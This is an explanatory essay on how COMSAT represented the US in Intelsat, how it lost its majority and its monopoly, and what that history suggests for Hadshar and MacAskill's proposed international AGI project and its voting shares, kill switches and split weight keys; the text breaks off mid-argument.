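# COMSAT and Intelsat as a model for US participation in an international AGI project

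## What was COMSAT, and who controlled it?

The Communications Satellite Corporation, or COMSAT, was a private, for-profit American company with shareholders that also represented the United States in Intelsat, an international organisation. Congress provided for COMSAT in the Communications Satellite Act of 1962. The US, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and manage a global satellite communications system. Until Intelsat was privatised in 2001, its members put up the capital, paid for the service they used and earned a return on their investment.

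COMSAT, a satellite company of the 1960s, held the American share and cast the American vote in Intelsat, which is now one of the suggested models for building artificial intelligence internationally. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, considers how states might design a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), if there is to be one. It defines AGI as an AI model, or a collection of models, that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. People usually compare such a project to the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN. Hadshar and MacAskill add early Intelsat because they expect the main uses of AGI to be commercial rather than military or scientific. Any joint project would need somebody to play COMSAT's part for the US, but how far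 COMSAT answered to the US government is less clear than it first appears.

### Why Congress chose a company

In the summer of 1960, AT&T told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American communications companies, that it planned a global satellite system. AT&T owned most of the domestic telephone service and almost all international telephony originating in the US, and had done some of the most important early research on communications satellites. Its engineers were working on medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky as seen from the ground.

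The choice of orbit had political consequences because it determined which countries could afford to join. The economist Levin explained in *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites* (1965) that a medium-altitude system needed about fifteen to forty fairly simple satellites at about 6,000 nautical miles, and that two ground stations could communicate only while the same satellite was in view of both. A synchronous system used more complex satellites at 19,300 nautical miles, where they keep pace with the earth's rotation and appear stationary. Three of them could cover virtually all the inhabited world. A ground station would cost about $9.4 million on average for the medium-altitude system and $1.3 million for the synchronous one. AT&T's medium-altitude design therefore suited rich countries with heavy traffic.

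The Kennedy administration wanted satellite service to reach poorer countries too. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first man in space, Kennedy asked his aides how the US could win the space race. Vice President Lyndon Johnson's report recommended a moon landing and a global satellite communications system, and Kennedy announced both to Congress in May. The US trailed in the space race overall but led in communications satellites. Forethought lists the administration's other aims as reaching developing countries first, keeping them from communism, spreading American culture and drawing their economies away from the former colonial powers. Most telephone traffic ran between the US and Europe, so a company following demand had little reason to pursue these aims. AT&T's plan was probably the quickest way to an international service, though not to a global one. The administration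 was in a hurry, but it wasn't willing to accept the wrong system to save time.

The departments disagreed through 1961 about who should own the system. The Defense Department preferred private ownership because it feared that legislation for a public system would take too long. The State Department wanted public ownership so that it could negotiate with foreign governments itself, and because it thought this would look better abroad. The Justice Department also leaned towards public ownership, out of concern about monopoly. In *Interview with Nicholas Katzenbach* (Seavey, 1985), Katzenbach, a Justice Department lawyer, recalled that the FCC had sent Congress a bill under which the carriers (the regulated companies, such as AT&T, that sell communications services to the public) would own the new company. Senator Estes Kefauver had a rival bill for public ownership. According to *The Communications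 Satellite Corporation* (Schrader, 1965), Katzenbach devised the mixed scheme that Congress adopted, which fell between the positions of Kefauver's camp and the supporters of full private ownership led by Senator Robert Kerr.

Senate opponents, including Kefauver and Wayne Morse, called the bill a giveaway. They had a case. As Schrader put the argument, taxpayers had already financed nearly everything an operational satellite system needed, and private shareholders would now collect the profits. Detailed alternatives also existed. Under one, NASA would set up the satellites, the government would keep ownership, and contractors would operate them for a fee. Under another, a government corporation modeled on the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company, would run the system and rent out channels.

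By Levin's account, these plans lost because Congress believed that costs, scarce radio frequencies and excess capacity left room for only one system in the foreseeable future. One 1960 estimate put the capacity of a twenty-satellite system at 7,800 voice channels by 1970, while even liberal forecasts put demand that year at 4,650. Giving the only system to AT&T would shut out everybody else, and government ownership went against the country's long preference for private communications, so Congress was left with a joint venture. The House passed the bill by 354 votes to 9 in May 1962, the Senate passed an amended version by 66 to 11 on 17 August, and the House accepted the amendments by 372 to 10 on 27 August. Kennedy signed it on 31 August.

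### The terms of the 1962 Act

Section 102 of the U.S. Congress' *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* (1962) committed the country to establish a commercial satellite system with other countries "as expeditiously as practicable", and to give care and attention to serving less developed countries. The United States would participate through a private corporation regulated by the government. Section 305 authorised the corporation to plan, build, own and operate the system, alone or with foreign governments and businesses, and to rent channels to American carriers. Section 301 formally made it a for-profit company and not "an agency or establishment of the United States Government".

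Congress reserved half of COMSAT's shares for carriers approved by the FCC and opened the other half to other investors. No investor other than a carrier could hold more than 10 per cent of the voting stock, and foreigners could hold at most a fifth of the shares not held by carriers. The board had fifteen directors, all American citizens. The carriers elected six, the other shareholders elected six, and the President appointed three to three-year terms with the Senate's consent. No carrier could vote for more than three candidates.

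The Act placed an unusual number of supervisors over the company. The President was to review its activities continuously and supervise its dealings with foreign governments and international bodies, to keep them consistent with the national interest and foreign policy. COMSAT had to notify the State Department whenever it opened business negotiations abroad, and the Department would advise it on foreign policy. NASA would sell it launches at cost and advise it on technical matters.

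The FCC had the most powers over COMSAT. It regulated rates and approved the technical characteristics of the system, and COMSAT needed its permission to borrow or to issue shares after the initial issue. It could also block or order substantial additions to the system. If the Secretary of State advised that a link to a particular foreign country was in the national interest, the FCC had to open proceedings to make COMSAT and the carriers provide it. If COMSAT acted against the purposes of the Act, the Attorney General could ask a federal court to stop it.

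Levin judged this apparatus more comprehensive and complex than the supervision of ordinary carriers, and called it "unprecedented" in both respects. He also saw that Congress was trying to go beyond regulation and shape management's goals from inside by deciding who sat on the board.

### Shareholders who were also customers

In October 1962, Kennedy nominated incorporators to set up COMSAT, and they served as its first board. In June 1964 the company raised $200 million (about $2 billion in today's money) by selling 10 million shares at $20 each. Investors asked for more shares than were available.

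The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Communications Satellite Corporation* lists AT&T, ITT and Western Union among the buyers of the carriers' half. The 10 per cent ceiling did not apply to carriers, so AT&T's holding could in principle have approached half the company, unless the FCC used its power to make one carrier sell shares to another. The voting rule limited AT&T's control by allowing it to elect only three of the fifteen directors, the same number as the President appointed. But Schrader pointed out that two large carriers could between them elect all six of the carriers' directors.

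The carriers were also odd owners because COMSAT's business was to lease channels to them, so they wanted its prices low. AT&T's submarine cables also competed with satellites for the same traffic. In COMSAT History's *Joseph V Charyk Vol 2*, an interviewer asked Joseph Charyk, COMSAT's first president, how the board had worked with AT&T "heavily represented" on it. Charyk answered that the carriers' directors abstained when the board discussed exactly how the company should enter the domestic market. Abstention dealt with the most obvious conflicts, but it also meant that up to six directors took no part in large decisions.

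### Whom did the President's directors serve?

On paper, the government's most direct control over COMSAT came from the three directors the President appointed. Private shareholders elected the other twelve, with six chosen by the carriers and six by the public shareholders, and a majority required eight votes. The presidential directors therefore held the balance of power only when the carriers' six and the public shareholders' six were on opposite sides, though Schrader thought it reasonable to assume that they would have it.

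Within two months of the Act, the Attorney General considered whose interests the three presidential directors were supposed to serve. In an opinion of 25 October 1962, published as the Justice Department's *Communications Satellite Corporation* (1963), he concluded that these directors and the incorporators held private offices. According to Schrader, he reasoned that nomination by the President and confirmation by the Senate do not by themselves make someone an officer of the United States. That depends on the kind of office the statute creates, and this one created a private office. Schrader also found some indication in the Senate record that these directors were to be fiduciaries of the corporation, with a legal duty to put its interests first.

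On that reading, a presidential director owed COMSAT the same loyalty as the other twelve directors did, and could not simply vote as the White House wished when this would hurt the company. Section 303 did not give the President power to instruct the three presidential directors or to dismiss them before their terms ended. Schrader thought the question was still open to interpretation, and Kennedy gave mixed signals. In *Letter to the Incorporators of the Communications Satellite Corporation*, he told the holders of these private offices that he expected work "in the highest tradition of the public service". The same tension arises at other companies. Elson (2017) argues that government shareholders and directors in general are bad for the other directors and, in the end, for investors.

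Later presidents used the seats in different ways. The White House (1975) announced the reappointment of Frederic Donner, a former chairman of General Motors and an unlikely channel for official policy. In 1988 Ronald Reagan chose Thomas Griscom, who had left his job as a White House assistant the month before (Reagan Library, 1988). Griscom may well have known what the administration wanted, but his legal position was the same as Donner's.

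The seats could even work against the government. Levin reports that people at the time questioned whether the US could disown anything COMSAT did abroad while the President appointed three of its directors, and whether small investors would take those appointments as an official endorsement of the stock. It would be too strong to call the seats useless, but they probably gave the government more responsibility for COMSAT than control over it.

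### How Washington instructed COMSAT

The federal government, rather than COMSAT's board, controlled the company's conduct abroad. In January 1965 the President delegated his supervision of COMSAT's foreign relations to the Secretary of State, under an order summarised in The IT Law Wiki's *Executive Order 11191*. The State Department and the FCC then disagreed over which of them had final authority over instructions concerning satellite facilities. The FCC held that Congress had given no other agency the power to review its regulatory decisions. The State Department answered that the public interest, which the FCC was responsible for protecting, might have to give way to the national interest, which was the President's responsibility.

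In August 1966 the agencies approved a written procedure for instructing COMSAT. *Greater Coordination and a More Effective Policy Needed for International Telecommunications Facilities* (Staats, 1978), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, describes how it worked. COMSAT sent the agenda of each meeting of Intelsat's governing committee to the State Department, the FCC and the President's telecommunications office at least four weeks ahead. Each agency marked the items it wanted a say in, and COMSAT could not act on those until it received instructions. On important matters, COMSAT was to tell the agencies early what position it wanted to take. The State Department collected the agencies' views and sent COMSAT its instructions by letter, usually in private.

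This gave the government real authority, since COMSAT could not lawfully cast the American vote however it liked. But the agencies worked from an agenda that COMSAT circulated, and often from a position that COMSAT had proposed. Officials told Staats that nobody kept minutes of their meetings with the company. The procedure also failed to resolve the dispute between the State Department and the FCC, and a former FCC official said that its drafters had kept it vague on purpose. A COMSAT official explained that when the company was unsure how to act at an Intelsat meeting, it looked to the State Department.

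The purchase of the Intelsat V satellites strained the arrangement. From 1974 the FCC worried that Intelsat was ordering new satellites without a plan for using the ones it had. More than once it had COMSAT instructed to press for such a plan, with little result. In February 1976 COMSAT applied to the FCC for permission to take part in building seven Intelsat V satellites. The FCC had still not ruled in September, when Intelsat's board was due to vote. The State Department, with the FCC's approval, told COMSAT that the government had "no objection" to its supporting the purchase. It also told COMSAT to read out a statement that the American regulators had not yet decided, and to have the statement attached to the record of the meeting. COMSAT objected to the attachment, which it thought would confuse people about the American commitment, and the agencies dropped that requirement.

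The FCC may have given away its own power by letting COMSAT vote for the purchase. It had ignored its own 1974 policy, which called for COMSAT to apply early enough for the FCC to consider the case before Intelsat voted. Officials at the State Department and the telecommunications office believed that the FCC could no longer refuse permission for a purchase it had let COMSAT support. COMSAT's officials, who wanted the satellites, agreed. Staats, Congress's auditor, recommended that Congress settle the matter by law. The FCC would have final authority over instructions on regulatory questions and the President over those on foreign policy, with a presidential override where the national interest clearly required it. COMSAT would receive no final instruction to take part in building a facility until it had a licence for it. The need for such a proposal sixteen years after the Act suggests that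 the lack of a single authority over COMSAT was a bigger problem than the company's disobedience.

### Agency, regulated firm or contractor?

COMSAT fits none of the usual categories well. It was not an agency, since its money came from investors, its officers served at the pleasure of its board, and a federal appeals court, in an opinion by Judge MacKinnon, described its purpose as developing a profitable technology. Schrader was less sure that the Act's statement that COMSAT was not an agency would hold up. He noted that in July 1963 the FCC approved a $600,000 bank loan to the company but restricted $500,000 of it to research and design study. COMSAT complained that the FCC was invading the management function of its directors. Schrader thought that if somebody sued over an injury, a court might disregard the Act's label because the government supervised the company's operations and finances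 in detail.

COMSAT was also more than a regulated private firm like AT&T. The FCC could set AT&T's rates and refuse it permission to lay a new cable, but the president appointed none of AT&T's directors, and no statute made the company the country's representative in an international body.

Unlike a contractor, which does what the government pays it to do, COMSAT paid NASA for its launches and had its own capital at stake in the system. Schrader's example of a company close to the state was the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that did research for the Air Force and that he considered a government instrumentality in all but name.

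The 1966 procedure offers a better comparison. It describes COMSAT's role as similar in some respects to that of other American delegates to international bodies. COMSAT took instructions, as delegates do. But unlike an ordinary delegate, it had a financial stake in the votes, and its directors had to answer to shareholders when Intelsat decided what to build and what to charge.

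## How did COMSAT lead Intelsat, and why did it lose that position?

When Congress passed the 1962 Act, COMSAT had no international organisation to join. The US had committed itself to a global system without consulting the countries that would have to connect to it, and its officials had given little thought to what those countries might accept. Two years later, the US had a treaty under which COMSAT held most of the votes, managed the system and signed the contracts. It got these terms partly by agreeing that they would be temporary.

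### Two years to an interim agreement

According to Forethought, the negotiations went quickly partly because few countries were involved. Within a month of the Act, American officials decided not to negotiate through the United Nations or with developing countries. They feared that the Soviet Union would stall talks at the UN. They also wanted votes weighted by use of the system, while developing countries would probably have asked for one vote per country. The officials expected most opposition to come from European governments, which had colonial cable and radio networks to protect.

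Britain and Canada asked for the first talks, which took place in September 1962. European governments met three times in 1963 to decide whether and how to join. They considered threatening to build a rival system, but they didn't have the technology, so they bargained as a bloc. This suited the US, since one negotiation was quicker than several, but the US insisted on bringing Canada, Japan and Australia to an exploratory meeting in Rome in February 1964 as a counterweight to the Europeans. The final talks took place in Washington that July, and the interim agreements opened for signature on 20 August.

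Another reason for the US to hurry was that companies planned to greatly expand transatlantic cable capacity by 1966, which could have taken customers from the satellites. The government pressed AT&T to tell its European partners that it preferred satellites wherever either technology would work.

In return for accepting American control, the Europeans got a promise to renegotiate. Both sides expected the American technological lead to shrink, so Europe wanted to leave the permanent terms for later, while the US wanted the interim terms to last as long as possible. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (reproduced by the British Foreign Office, 1966) required a report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969 and set 1 January 1970 as the target for bringing them into force. But the interim terms would continue until new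 ones replaced them, so the US would keep control if the deadline was missed. The permanent agreement came into force in February 1973, three years late.

### Counting the votes

The Interim Communications Satellite Committee governed Intelsat. Each signatory (the government or telecommunications body that invested for a country) had votes equal to its quota, or percentage share of the investment. The US government's *Definitive Arrangements for INTELSAT* (1967) says that negotiators based the quotas mainly on forecasts of the long-distance telephone traffic that satellites could carry in 1968. Domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres counted too, so traffic with Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico raised the American quota.

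The treaty's annex gives the initial US quota as 61.0 per cent. Forethought gives 60.1, which looks like a slip, because the annex's nineteen quotas add up to exactly 100 only with 61.0. The difference matters because those quotas would shrink in proportion to make room for other countries, which could receive at most 17 per cent between them. The US quota could therefore fall to 61.0 × 0.83 = 50.6 per cent, which is still a majority. Starting from 60.1, it could have fallen to 49.9, and COMSAT could have lost an ordinary vote.

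With a guaranteed majority, COMSAT could pass routine matters alone and block any proposal. But for fourteen kinds of decision, it also needed at least 12.5 points of the vote from other members. These decisions included the type of satellite, the main budget categories, the charges to users, large contracts, launches and COMSAT's pay as manager. If the committee failed to decide within 60 days, the requirement dropped to 8.5 points for the choice of satellites for global coverage, and for the budgets, contracts and launches for the first two phases of the system.

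| | At the start | If newcomers took the full 17 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| COMSAT, for the US | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| European signatories | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |
| Votes needed for an important decision | 73.5 | 63.1 |
| Votes needed after 60 days, where allowed | 69.5 | 59.1 |

At the start, COMSAT, Canada, Australia and Japan together had 69.5 votes, four short of the 73.5 needed for an important decision. Britain had 8.4 votes, and France and West Germany had 6.1 each, so the support of any one of them was enough to make up the difference. Europe could hold up a decision only if all three opposed it together. Where the 60-day rule applied, even their joint opposition could only delay the decision, because 69.5 votes were then exactly enough.

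Europe's position would weaken as Intelsat grew. Forethought interprets the 12.5-point rule to mean the US needed at least some European votes, which is true under the original quotas. But once newcomers held the full 17 points, they could give COMSAT its 12.5-point margin without European votes. The non-European founders would also become less useful to the US, because their 7.1 votes would no longer be enough for the 60-day rule.

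The treaty required the committee to try for unanimity, and Forethought reports that it made most decisions unanimously. This is only weak evidence that the allies were satisfied, because a member that expects to lose a vote has good reason to settle beforehand. COMSAT also had good reason to settle, since it needed allied support for anything expensive.

### Investor, manager and seller

COMSAT represented the US in Intelsat, managed the system for all the members, and was the only company from which American carriers could get Intelsat's capacity. Its interests in these roles sometimes conflicted.

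COMSAT had to contribute 61 per cent of the system's estimated $200 million cost, or $122 million. As manager, it also drew up the annual budgets, recommended which satellites to build, selected contractors and signed the contracts in its own name. The other members sent their contributions to COMSAT and had to repay their share of what it had spent before the agreements existed. The new contracting rules did not cover contracts COMSAT had already placed, including one for Intelsat's first satellite.

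As manager, COMSAT could therefore recommend a satellite and then cast 61 per cent of the votes on its own recommendation. It also agreed its management fee with a committee in which it had the majority. The main protection against abuse was the 12.5-point rule, which covered the type of satellite, contracts above $500,000 and the management fee. Members could nominate technicians to help assess designs, but the committee's choices among them needed COMSAT's approval.

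COMSAT also took direction from both the State Department, which instructed its vote, and the committee, which set the policies it had to follow as manager. As a seller, it had a commercial reason to keep rival satellites out of the American market. This commercial interest caused the most trouble later, when Intelsat had to consider whether rival systems would harm it and COMSAT took part in the discussions.

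### What Intelsat achieved, and what its members disliked

Intelsat launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965, with 240 telephone circuits and one television channel. By 1969 Intelsat's satellites covered the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Ocean basins, in time to broadcast the moon landing. This coverage came later than the treaty's target of late 1967, but only eight years after Kennedy's speech to Congress. Membership grew from eleven countries to 68 by early 1969. The Soviet rival, Intersputnik, started only in 1971 and stayed small.

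Much of the allies' dissatisfaction was about control and national opportunity, and it's hard to call COMSAT's loss of its position a failure of management. In statements collected in the INTELSAT Plenipotentiary Conference's *Committee I* (1969), Canada asked for a management body that was an integral part of the organisation, and Switzerland supported a permanent organisation with its own legal personality. The Swiss delegate added that about half the members of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency, had not found it possible to join Intelsat on the existing terms. Quotas also caused friction. Almost every member had asked for a larger one at some point, according to a US government paper on voting.

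Contracts were also a sensitive subject because, as the US government acknowledged in its 1967 proposal, every country wanted a chance to take part in research and manufacturing. But under the treaty, quality and price came first, and work was spread among members only when bids were comparable. This favoured American companies, which had the most experience. Even when bids were equal, work was meant to be distributed in proportion to quotas, so the US would still have received about 61 per cent. Members could use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, but only in Intelsat's own equipment, so a European company could not use them to build a competing system.

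A competing system would also have needed an American rocket, because Europe had no launcher for such satellites. *NSAM 338* (1965), a White House directive on foreign communications satellites, committed the US to promoting a single global system and reserved its right to refuse space technology to other countries. The White House applied the same limits to help with launches. The directive, at least as revised in July 1967, allowed officials to refuse but did not require them to, although Forethought's timeline describes it as a ban on launching satellites from outside Intelsat. Even so, a European government planning a satellite could not count on getting a launch.

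The US didn't want to stop European rocketry altogether. Rostow (1966), in *Policy Concerning US Cooperation with the European Launcher Development Organization (ELDO)*, set out an offer to help Europe's launcher organisation, subject to the satellite policy and to American rules against spreading ballistic missile technology. Launchers probably gave the US more power over regional satellites than COMSAT's votes did, because a European government could ignore a vote but still needed a rocket to reach orbit.

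### The definitive agreements

In October 1967 the US proposed to keep most of the existing structure. It would accept a 50 per cent limit on any member's vote and a two-thirds majority for substantive decisions. On those terms COMSAT would have kept its veto but needed other members with nearly 17 per cent of the vote to pass a substantive decision. By February 1969 the US wanted COMSAT to remain manager for the foreseeable future. It would accept regional systems only if the Europeans insisted and Intelsat's board found them economically and technically compatible with the global system.

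COMSAT helped prepare these positions, including the ones about its own future. Its assistant general counsel sat with lawyers from the State Department, the FCC and the President's telecommunications office on a committee that considered whether Intelsat should become a legal person. COMSAT argued that it shouldn't. In a memorandum among the US government papers, the company warned of "severe tax consequences to Comsat" unless the tax authorities ruled otherwise. It also said that some partners wanted the change in order to reduce COMSAT's influence, which was probably true, although COMSAT had its own interest in the outcome.

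The conference opened in Washington on 24 February 1969, with about 400 delegates from 63 of the 68 members, according to COMSAT's *About 400 Delegates, Observers Attend INTELSAT Conference* (1969). Leonard Marks, who led the American delegation, thought one conference would be enough, a friend told the COMSAT History Project, but the negotiations took more than two years.

The other members were divided rather than united against the US. Malaysia opposed regional systems in any form because it expected rich countries to take the profitable traffic and leave poor ones to pay for the global system. Indonesia, with more than 3,000 islands to connect, wanted to keep both domestic and regional satellites possible. At a second conference in early 1970, Japan and Australia proposed a compromise, which a working group turned into a draft. The final conference approved the text in May 1971. The agreement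 opened for signature on 20 August 1971 and came into force on 12 February 1973.

The new treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), tied each member's investment to its actual use of the system. No governor on the new board could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, and the other governors shared any excess equally. The board could take a substantive decision either with two-thirds of the votes, cast by at least four governors, or with the support of all but three governors, however many votes those three held. With 40 per cent of the votes, COMSAT could block the first route alone but needed three other governors to block the second, so it no longer had a guaranteed veto.

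COMSAT lost its role as manager more slowly. Its management contract ran for six years from the treaty's entry into force, until February 1979. An international director general had to take office by the end of 1976 and supervise COMSAT from then on. The permanent management was to contract out as much technical work as practicable, so COMSAT could still hope to win some of it. The treaty also dropped the rule about procurement quotas and required open international tenders. If bids were equally good, Intelsat would choose the one that encouraged worldwide competition.

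The treaty kept the goal of a single global system but allowed members to set up separate ones. A country that wanted separate international satellites had to consult Intelsat's Assembly of Parties, where each country had one vote. The Assembly would consider whether the satellites were technically compatible with Intelsat's and whether they would do Intelsat "significant economic harm". It had six months to give its findings, which were only recommendations.

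COMSAT worried about how the American government would use its rockets, and in December 1970 COMSAT's president, Joseph Charyk, wrote to the State Department about launches for other countries' regional satellites. Johnson (1971) replied in *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)* that the talks with Europe followed an instruction from the President, who wanted European participation in the space programme after Apollo. The government held the launcher monopoly and could use it to bargain for other aims. France and Germany launched their Symphonie satellite on an American rocket in 1974, and Europe's own launcher, Ariane, followed in 1979.

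In the long run, the 40 per cent limit may have mattered less than the decision to tie each country's votes to its use of the system. By 1990 the US share was about a quarter, according to the magazine Regulation (1990), and Britain, with 13 per cent, was the only other country above 10 per cent. Even without the limit, COMSAT would have lost its majority as other countries' traffic grew.

The US had expected to lose influence. According to Forethought, the US cared most about the early choices, especially the type of satellite, and had already secured a geostationary system that could serve poorer countries. COMSAT's shareholders benefited less from this exchange than the government did, because the concessions included the company's management role and voting power.

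### How COMSAT lost its monopoly

After 1979, COMSAT remained the American signatory and the only American seller of Intelsat's capacity. Intelsat carried about two-thirds of transoceanic telecommunications in the early 1980s, but the Cato Institute's *Great Satellite Shootout* reports that it used an average of only 49.7 per cent of its circuits in 1981–83. The FCC had therefore been reasonable to worry in the 1970s about unused satellites.

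From 1983, several American companies asked the FCC for permission to run their own international satellites. In 1984 President Reagan determined that separate systems were in the national interest. The Second Circuit's *Alpha Lyracom Space Communications, Inc. v. Communications Satellite Corporation* (1991) explains that the new companies could sell or lease capacity long-term but could not connect to the public telephone network. They also needed authorisation from at least one foreign authority and had to go through Intelsat's consultation on economic harm. The FCC gave its general approval in 1985. COMSAT therefore kept its most important market for the time being, but the government no longer wanted to defend its whole monopoly.

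One of the newcomers, PanAmSat, sued COMSAT under the antitrust laws. It alleged that COMSAT and other signatories had passed a resolution to boycott competing systems, delayed the consultations and priced their services without regard to cost. COMSAT answered that it was immune as the country's representative. In 1991 the appeals court agreed that COMSAT was immune for what it did as a signatory, reasoning that Congress could not have meant the company to take part in Intelsat under government direction and face antitrust liability for doing so. But the immunity did not cover COMSAT's business as a carrier at home, and the court let PanAmSat rewrite its complaint accordingly. The trial judge granted COMSAT summary judgment on all the claims in *Alpha Lyracom Space Communications v. Comsat Corp* (Southern District of New York, 1996).

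The 1991 decision legally separated COMSAT's roles, but in practice the same company could vote on its competitors' plans and compete with them for customers. Those competitors could sue only over its commercial conduct, not its votes.

Congress withdrew this protection in the ORBIT Act of March 2000. Under *47 USC 765a*, COMSAT lost any privileges and immunities it had as a signatory, and remained immune only when it carried out specific, written instructions from the government. The Act's purpose was to privatise Intelsat and Inmarsat, the international maritime satellite organisation. Forethought's timeline lists the Act under 2001 and describes it as a law to privatise COMSAT, but COMSAT had always been private.

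By then Intelsat had lost much of its original purpose. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988, and cables took over Intelsat's telephone traffic between fixed points. Competition forced Intelsat to cut prices in rich countries, and its rules against price discrimination required it to give poorer countries the same cuts. With the Cold War over, the US had less reason to support a system that benefited poorer countries. Intelsat transferred five satellites to a new Dutch company in 1998 and became a private company in 2001.

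Lockheed Martin, the American defence company, bought COMSAT in 2000 and soon began to break up the business. The Litigation Recovery Trust filed a *Provisional Petition to Deny* at the FCC, objecting to applications by Lockheed Martin and COMSAT to transfer licences to two buyers. One of the buyers was Intelsat, which COMSAT had once managed.

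## What do Hadshar and MacAskill propose, and would it need a COMSAT?

In 2025 Hadshar and MacAskill argued that if states want a joint AGI project, Intelsat shows that one can work for a technology with both commercial and strategic value, and that even the leading country can gain from it. They did not claim that states should build AGI together, or that Intelsat is clearly a better model than CERN or the Manhattan Project.

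Intelsat is good evidence for this because the US could have managed without it. By Forethought's account, the US had the technology and the money, and no foreign government was seriously pressing it to share. It shared anyway, because imposing a system on other countries would have spoiled the propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and because the system needed ground stations that those countries had to build or let Americans build. The Europeans got access to the technology and a say in running the system. Intelsat then kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for over a decade. Its success shows that such an arrangement can work, but a single case is weak evidence of how often it would.

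Hadshar and MacAskill expect an international AGI project to give the US allied talent and resources, more influence over how AI develops elsewhere, and greater legitimacy. Allies would get cutting-edge AI and some influence over it. The benefit to allies is clearer, since they may otherwise have no say at all. The benefit to the US depends on how much its government thinks it needs other countries' help.

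Hadshar and MacAskill think weighted votes could make this bargain acceptable, as in Intelsat, where COMSAT held a majority but needed allied votes for important decisions. They also think states could set up a project quickly, since Intelsat took only two years to negotiate. If AGI arrived within five years of their writing, there would be little time for a treaty open to all countries. They therefore suggest starting with a few allies who have full access to the technology, and offering others a more limited membership later. But leaving out China could make a race or a war more likely.

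Interim terms would also save time, as they did in 1964. But Hadshar and MacAskill concede that the US may be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control if it expects its dominance in AI to grow. This could be a serious obstacle, because a government that expects AI to speed up AI research would probably expect its lead to grow.

Their last argument is that an international project can influence which technology gets built. Through Intelsat, the US government got geostationary satellites instead of AT&T's medium-altitude ones. An AGI project could similarly favour safe and beneficial applications by funding them, creating markets for them and banning unsafe ones. But steering AI would take a long series of decisions, whereas the choice of orbit was a single decision about hardware, so it would matter more than it did in Intelsat who held the votes later on.

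In their 2025 paper, Hadshar and MacAskill leave open who should join, how to set the voting shares, how to divide the benefits, which technologies to spread or restrict, and how to enforce the agreement if one member gains a decisive advantage. They also leave open whether an international AGI project is desirable, and accept that the Intelsat model is moot if centralising AGI development is both undesirable and avoidable.

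### MacAskill's design of January 2026

MacAskill answered many of these questions in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls the note a work in progress and "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". He tentatively prefers an international project to a US government project, regulated private development or a UN-led project. He wants to prevent any one country from controlling superintelligence, and to give the developer a temporary monopoly so it can slow down or pause at dangerous moments. His main worries are bureaucracy, bad decisions and too much power in one place.

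In a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill says he has become more hesitant since first writing it. He now thinks it more likely that AI will only modestly speed up research on its own software, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Forethought does not plan to take most of this work further, according to its *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), but the design is still useful because it is specific enough to check.

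The project would have nine founding members. Five are the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but MacAskill leaves it out as a founder to make China more likely to join. Taiwan and China could both become members later.

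The US would get 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would be reserved for countries in good standing, meaning those that had not trained very large models without permission or attacked a member. Half of this would be split equally between those countries and half in proportion to population. The project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to other countries, companies and individuals.

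Founders would invest in proportion to their equity. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue, and he wants the project's runs to be several times larger than they would otherwise be. Even for a $1 trillion project, the US would have to invest $520 billion, about 260 times the inflation-adjusted amount COMSAT raised in 1964.

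One or more AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, would build the models under contract, and the project would own the results. Companies could also buy shares, but only countries would vote. Member countries would prohibit training runs outside the project that use more than 10^27 arithmetic operations (FLOP), unless the project approved and supervised them. An AI company that didn't win a contract would therefore lose much of its freedom to compete at the frontier.

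MacAskill would restrain the US with physical and technical controls as well as votes. Half of the project's computing power would be outside American territory, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would encrypt the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and split the key among the founders so that unlocking the weights would take two-thirds of them. These measures are meant to stop the US from seizing the system once it works, but MacAskill admits that the US might not accept the kill switches. As a milder alternative, each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy its own.

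The treaty would be interim, like Intelsat's in 1964. The deadline for agreeing definitive arrangements would be five years after AGI or 2045, whichever came first. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, whether AGI had arrived. Intelsat's members missed their deadline by three years, during which the US kept its majority. MacAskill's draft treaty has no rule for a missed deadline, and the US could use its 52 per cent to block amendments, which need a two-thirds vote. The other founders would therefore rely largely on American goodwill or on the kill switches.

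MacAskill thinks the US might join to share costs, attract foreign researchers and get priority access to chips. Allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or to start a rival project, an "Airbus for AGI". He argues that these threats may not need to be very credible, because the terms require little of the US, and notes that the same was true of Intelsat. But he thinks a project is more likely if American leaders believe that an intelligence explosion, a very rapid self-reinforcing improvement in AI, is a real possibility, and he thinks they probably won't.

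### How far would 52 per cent go?

The US could decide routine matters alone, since they need only a simple majority. Major decisions, such as which aims to train into the AI, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights, need two-thirds of the votes. If all the equity voted, the US would need another 14.7 percentage points. The eight other founders hold 15 between them, so if no other country helped, the US would need almost all of their votes. If the eight had equal shares, losing one would leave the US with 65.1 per cent, short of two-thirds.

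The US could instead get the 14.7 points from countries that bought shares from the 23 per cent, so the voting weights alone would not guarantee the other founders a veto, even if they all voted together.

A bigger problem is that some of the equity doesn't vote. Companies get no votes, and the reserve for countries in good standing may not get any either, because Forethought's draft treaty promises non-members profits but lists influence over decisions only as a benefit of membership. MacAskill doesn't explain how to count these shares. If non-voting shares simply drop out of the total, the US position changes a lot:

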